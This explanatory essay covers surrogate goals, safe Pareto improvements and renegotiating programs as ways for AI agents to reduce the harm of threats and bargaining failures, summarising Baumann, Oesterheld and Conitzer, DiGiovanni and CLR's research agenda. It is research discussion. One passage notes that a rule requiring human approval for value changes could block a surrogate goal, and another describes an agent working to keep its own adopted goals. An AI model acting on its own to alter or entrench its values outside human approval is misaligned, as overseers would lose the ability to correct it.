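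A successor couldn't ignore every demand backed by a conditional harm, since the baker and the owner of the gold both rely on such demands. One reviewer of the original post pointed out that conditional threats are hard to tell apart from conditional bonuses. The baker offers bread to a customer who had none, while Alice offers to spare savings that Bob already had. A rule that pays the baker but not Alice would have to depend on what the customer and Bob each had at the start, which is the baseline problem again.

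## Making carried-out threats less harmful

However Bob bargains, someone may still threaten him and carry out the threat. Alice might wrongly expect him to pay, or he might wrongly think she is bluffing, and either mistake could cost him $10,000. Some researchers therefore look for ways to make failed threats less destructive.

### A decoy for the button

Suppose Bob designs a software agent to bargain for him and to value a plastic token as much as his $10,000 in savings. Alice has a second button that destroys the token. The agent is equally likely to pay her $1,000 whether she threatens the token or the savings. If destroying the token costs her $499 and destroying the savings costs her $500, she does slightly better by threatening the token. If the agent refuses and she carries out her threat, Bob keeps his savings and loses only the plastic token.

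Caring about the token is a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats away from what Bob really values and does little harm if thwarted. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann gives the example of a woman who faces death threats and decides to care strongly that no one makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extorter can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. Baumann doubts that people can change their goals like this on purpose, though he suggests that anger at flag-burning may work in a similar way. Designers could more easily build a surrogate goal into an AI system from the start.

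Suppose the agent pays 70% of the time, and Alice always punishes a refusal. Without the token, Bob loses an average of $3,700 per threat, $3,000 of it from the times she ruins him. With the token, he loses $700. Alice makes about $550 either way, so she has no reason to object.

These results depend on what the token costs her to destroy. The table shows what she does and Bob's average loss:

| Cost to Alice of destroying the token | Agent pays 70% of the time | Agent pays 30% of the time |
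|---|---|---|
| No token | Threatens the savings; $3,700 | Makes no threat; $0 |
| $2,000 | Threatens the savings; $3,700 | Makes no threat; $0 |
| $499 | Threatens the token; $700 | Makes no threat; $0 |
| $0 | Threatens the token; $700 | Threatens the token; $300 |

If the token is too expensive to destroy, Alice will keep threatening the savings. The platinum sphere would weigh almost 900 kilograms, so it would be a poor decoy. If the token is too cheap to destroy, she can profit from threatening people she would otherwise have left alone. Bob could keep the costs equal by having his agent care about Alice burning her own money, because burning $500 costs her exactly as much as pressing the original button.

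The agent must also give in to threats against the token as often as it would to threats against the money. If it pays 69% of the time to save the token and 70% of the time to save the money, Alice does better by threatening the money. If it pays more often to save the token than to save the money, Bob hands over more than he needs to.

Baumann considered making the surrogate goal deliberately unattractive to threateners, but thought this might provoke them to punish anyone who adopts it. Threateners would have to aim that punishment at the original goal, since a person still deciding whether to adopt a surrogate goal doesn't care about it yet. Alice might also threaten the token and the savings together to raise the stakes. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal without an upper limit, so that a threatener can raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger sphere.

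### Why Alice may not take the bait

Bob rarely knows exactly what each threat would cost Alice. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann counts this uncertainty as one of two main obstacles. Suppose Bob expects destroying the token to cost her $499, but the real cost is equally likely to be anything from $399 to $599. About half the time, she will find the savings a better target. He can prevent this by choosing a token that costs $100 less to destroy, but that makes threats more profitable. Alice would break even when 71% of targets refuse, compared with 67% before. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models this trade-off mathematically.

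The other obstacle is convincing Alice that Bob's agent cares about the token. People mostly judge what someone values by watching what they do. The agent spends every day looking after Bob's money but ideally wastes nothing on the token, so Alice sees plenty of evidence that it cares about the money and none that it cares about the token. To convince her, the agent could guard the token at Bob's expense, or Bob could let her inspect how the agent works.

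Baumann also suggests having the agent care about the token only when someone destroys it as part of a threat. That would keep the token from interfering with ordinary business, but the agent would have to tell threats from trade, and there is no agreed test for doing so.

Even if Alice believes that the agent cares, she may doubt that Bob will let it act, because he would be paying $1,000 to save a piece of plastic. If she expects him to stop the payment, she will threaten his savings instead. Bob therefore has to give up control of the agent's decision before she makes her threat.

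The agent might undermine the scheme too. Yudkowsky objected that an agent that really cared about platinum spheres would have a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to stop caring about them. Baumann answers that the agent could also care about keeping its new goals. He adds that an agent using updateless decision theory wouldn't need new goals, because it could follow a policy of taking threats against the token seriously.

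### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal aims to make both sides better off without changing who gives way. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) formalizes this idea. It defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to a game that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as the original game would have. Because of that certainty, nobody has to estimate how likely the players were to clash.

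In their example, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. A country without an army gets −5 against one that has an army, which gets 5, so both commissions would normally send one. The table gives the payoffs when the two countries make the same choice about armies, with Aliceland's first:

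| | Both send armies | Both send only their leaders | What the commissions are told to aim for without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The two parliaments tell their commissions to treat a clash between leaders as if it were a war, and not to send armies. For example, they could pay the commissioners according to the last column. The commissions then face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same demands. Whenever the commissions would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and all other outcomes stay the same.

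The false payoff for a clash is essential. If the commissions used the true payoffs, both would always demand the desert, and each country would get 1. This would be worse for a country that would otherwise have won the desert unopposed and got 2.

If each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, war would have broken out one time in 16. In that case, the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. They help more if war was more likely, but the parliaments don't need to know the odds.

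Each parliament tells its commission to follow the new instructions only if the other parliament has given matching ones, and otherwise to send an army and demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such conditional instructions can sustain any safe Pareto improvement, provided the original game would have given each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

The guarantee in the desert example rests on two assumptions about the commissions:

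- They never choose an option that does worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't affect how they play.
- They play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options or the scale of the payoffs.

The first assumption may fail if commissions can make further commitments or meet repeatedly. The second fails if names affect what commissioners choose. For example, commissioners might find it easier to risk an imaginary war than a real one, whatever their contracts say, and so demand the desert more often. That could turn a peaceful compromise into a loss for one country.

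Sometimes only one side has to change its instructions, as with Bob's token. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource. Robot 1 would try to steal it, so robot 2 guards it closely, which slows them both down. Robot 1's owner can forbid stealing and adjust the robot's rewards so that it chooses between projects as it did before. Robot 2 then no longer needs to guard the resource, and both owners gain.

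Checking the other side's instructions may be difficult. Bobbesia can see whether Aliceland has sent an army, but not necessarily how Aliceland pays its commissioners. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study improvements based on promises that the other side can check by watching what happens, such as a promise to disarm.

Oesterheld later pointed out a gap in the argument. The new instructions are better than leaving the matter to the commissions, but they may not be the best available. Aliceland might do better by ordering its commission to demand the desert with an army in every case, if it expects Bobbesia to give way.

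### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, try to close this gap with improvements that work whatever strategies the players start with. In their model, players simultaneously submit computer programs that can read each other's code. Each player picks the program that seems best given their possibly mistaken beliefs about the other player.

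In the main example, two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. Both people may insist on their favourite slot because each is confident that the other will yield.

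A renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining program, called its default, and adds a last step:

1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, follow the default.
2. If it does, work out what would happen if both sides followed their defaults.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, carry it out. Otherwise, stick to the default.

The assistants could still insist on slots 1 and 2, for example, but meet in slot 3 if they would otherwise fail to agree. Being willing to renegotiate might make the other side bargain harder. DiGiovanni and his co-authors prove that each player expects to do at least as well with some renegotiation program as without one, if the player is certain that nobody will punish them for using it.

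But the players may want different improvements. The first person could propose slot 1 as the fallback and the second could propose slot 2, which brings back the original dispute. DiGiovanni and his co-authors therefore let each program list several acceptable fallbacks. Each program can adjust its list in response to the other's, and a shared rule then picks an efficient outcome from those that appear on both lists.

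Each player can safely list a fallback that gives the other side no more than they would get by giving in completely. The second person gets 1 whether she gives in and accepts slot 1 or holds out and they fall back to slot 3, so this fallback gives her no reason to hold out. Tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would give her an average of 2, which would reward her for holding out.

With such fallbacks, each player gets at least what they would get from the efficient outcome they like least. This result also requires players to be certain that nobody will punish them for adding these fallbacks, and to add them whenever doing so doesn't lower their expected payoff. Here is what it guarantees in the meeting example and several earlier ones:

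| | If bargaining fails | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging a meeting | 0 each | 1 each |
| Chicken | −100 each | −1 each |
| Splitting $10 | $0 each | $0 each |
| Button, with a fixed demand of $1,000 | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 | Alice $10,000, Bob $9,000 |
| Button, with any demand up to $10,000 | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 | Alice $10,000, Bob $0 |

In Chicken, a crash leaves each driver worse off than tossing a coin would, and the guarantee removes about 97% of that loss. It does nothing for two people splitting $10, because getting none of the money is as bad as having no deal. The programs therefore help most when conflict is much worse than giving in. Players may do better than the guaranteed minimum, but DiGiovanni and his co-authors show that some beliefs will keep them from doing so.

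The lists also have a flaw, which DiGiovanni has since acknowledged. In the published version, a program offers its fallback even to an opponent who bargains harder because the fallback exists, so that opponent risks little by doing so. Withholding the fallback from such an opponent would probably solve the problem, but he hasn't yet confirmed this formally. This change would also require programs to check how their opponents would have bargained without the fallback.

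### The 2026 research agenda

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out plans for further work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems. DiGiovanni expects advanced systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that people or early AI systems could rule them out first, for example by binding themselves too hastily in a commitment race.

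A sensible precaution could also prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. Developers might forbid the system to change its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems might then kill everyone who could approve the change.

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current AI models endorse or suggest commitments that could rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for one. Other tests would check whether models suggest a safe Pareto improvement when it is clearly advisable, understand what counts as one, and look for relevant information before making a high-stakes commitment. The researchers want to start with simple conversations and then test negotiations between AI agents. They concede that clear failures may be rare and that results from today's models may not apply to later ones.

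The researchers also worry that training models to avoid these failures might "excessively delay commitments that would actually support SPIs" (safe Pareto improvements). Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. If Alice has already bound herself to threatening Bob's savings, it's too late for him to introduce a token. A model that had learned to distrust all early commitments might wait too long to protect itself. They therefore plan to focus on clear mistakes and leave models' general style of bargaining alone.

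Another open question is how to keep agents from demanding more because they expect conflict to be less harmful. An agent might demand 60% whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement, yet it might have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. Taking part then leaves the other side no worse off than refusing, but the prospect of the improvement has already raised the agent's demand. If the other side refuses, conflict is more likely than if nobody had thought of the improvement. The researchers disagree about whether an agent has to rule out this effect too.

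### Threats that still pay

A decoy leaves Alice's income intact. Baumann acknowledges that surrogate goals don't stop extorters from taking people's resources and growing more powerful, but he points out that Bob can combine them with other defences. The table shows average results when Alice threatens Bob and always punishes a refusal, with a token that costs about as much to destroy as the savings:

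| How often the agent pays | Alice's profit | Bob's loss without the token | Bob's loss with the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 70% of the time | $550 | $3,700 | $700 |
| A third of the time | $0 | $7,000 | $333 |
| Never | −$500 | $10,000 | $0 |

The token protects Bob only when he refuses a threat, so it helps him most if he always refuses. A policy of refusing gives Alice a reason not to threaten him, and the token protects him if she does anyway. But having the token may tempt Bob to refuse more often. That would make threatening the token less profitable than Alice expected, and she might punish him for the change. Baumann recommends introducing the surrogate goal before adopting a tougher policy, so that Alice directs any such punishment at the token.

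A decoy also can't deflect someone who wants to do the damage. If Alice enjoys ruining people, destroying a token won't satisfy her. She may also have other victims to frighten, and taking a man's savings will frighten them more than destroying his token. Baumann adds that if a woman's relatives each adopt a different surrogate goal, an extorter may still prefer to threaten her life, because that puts pressure on all of them at once.
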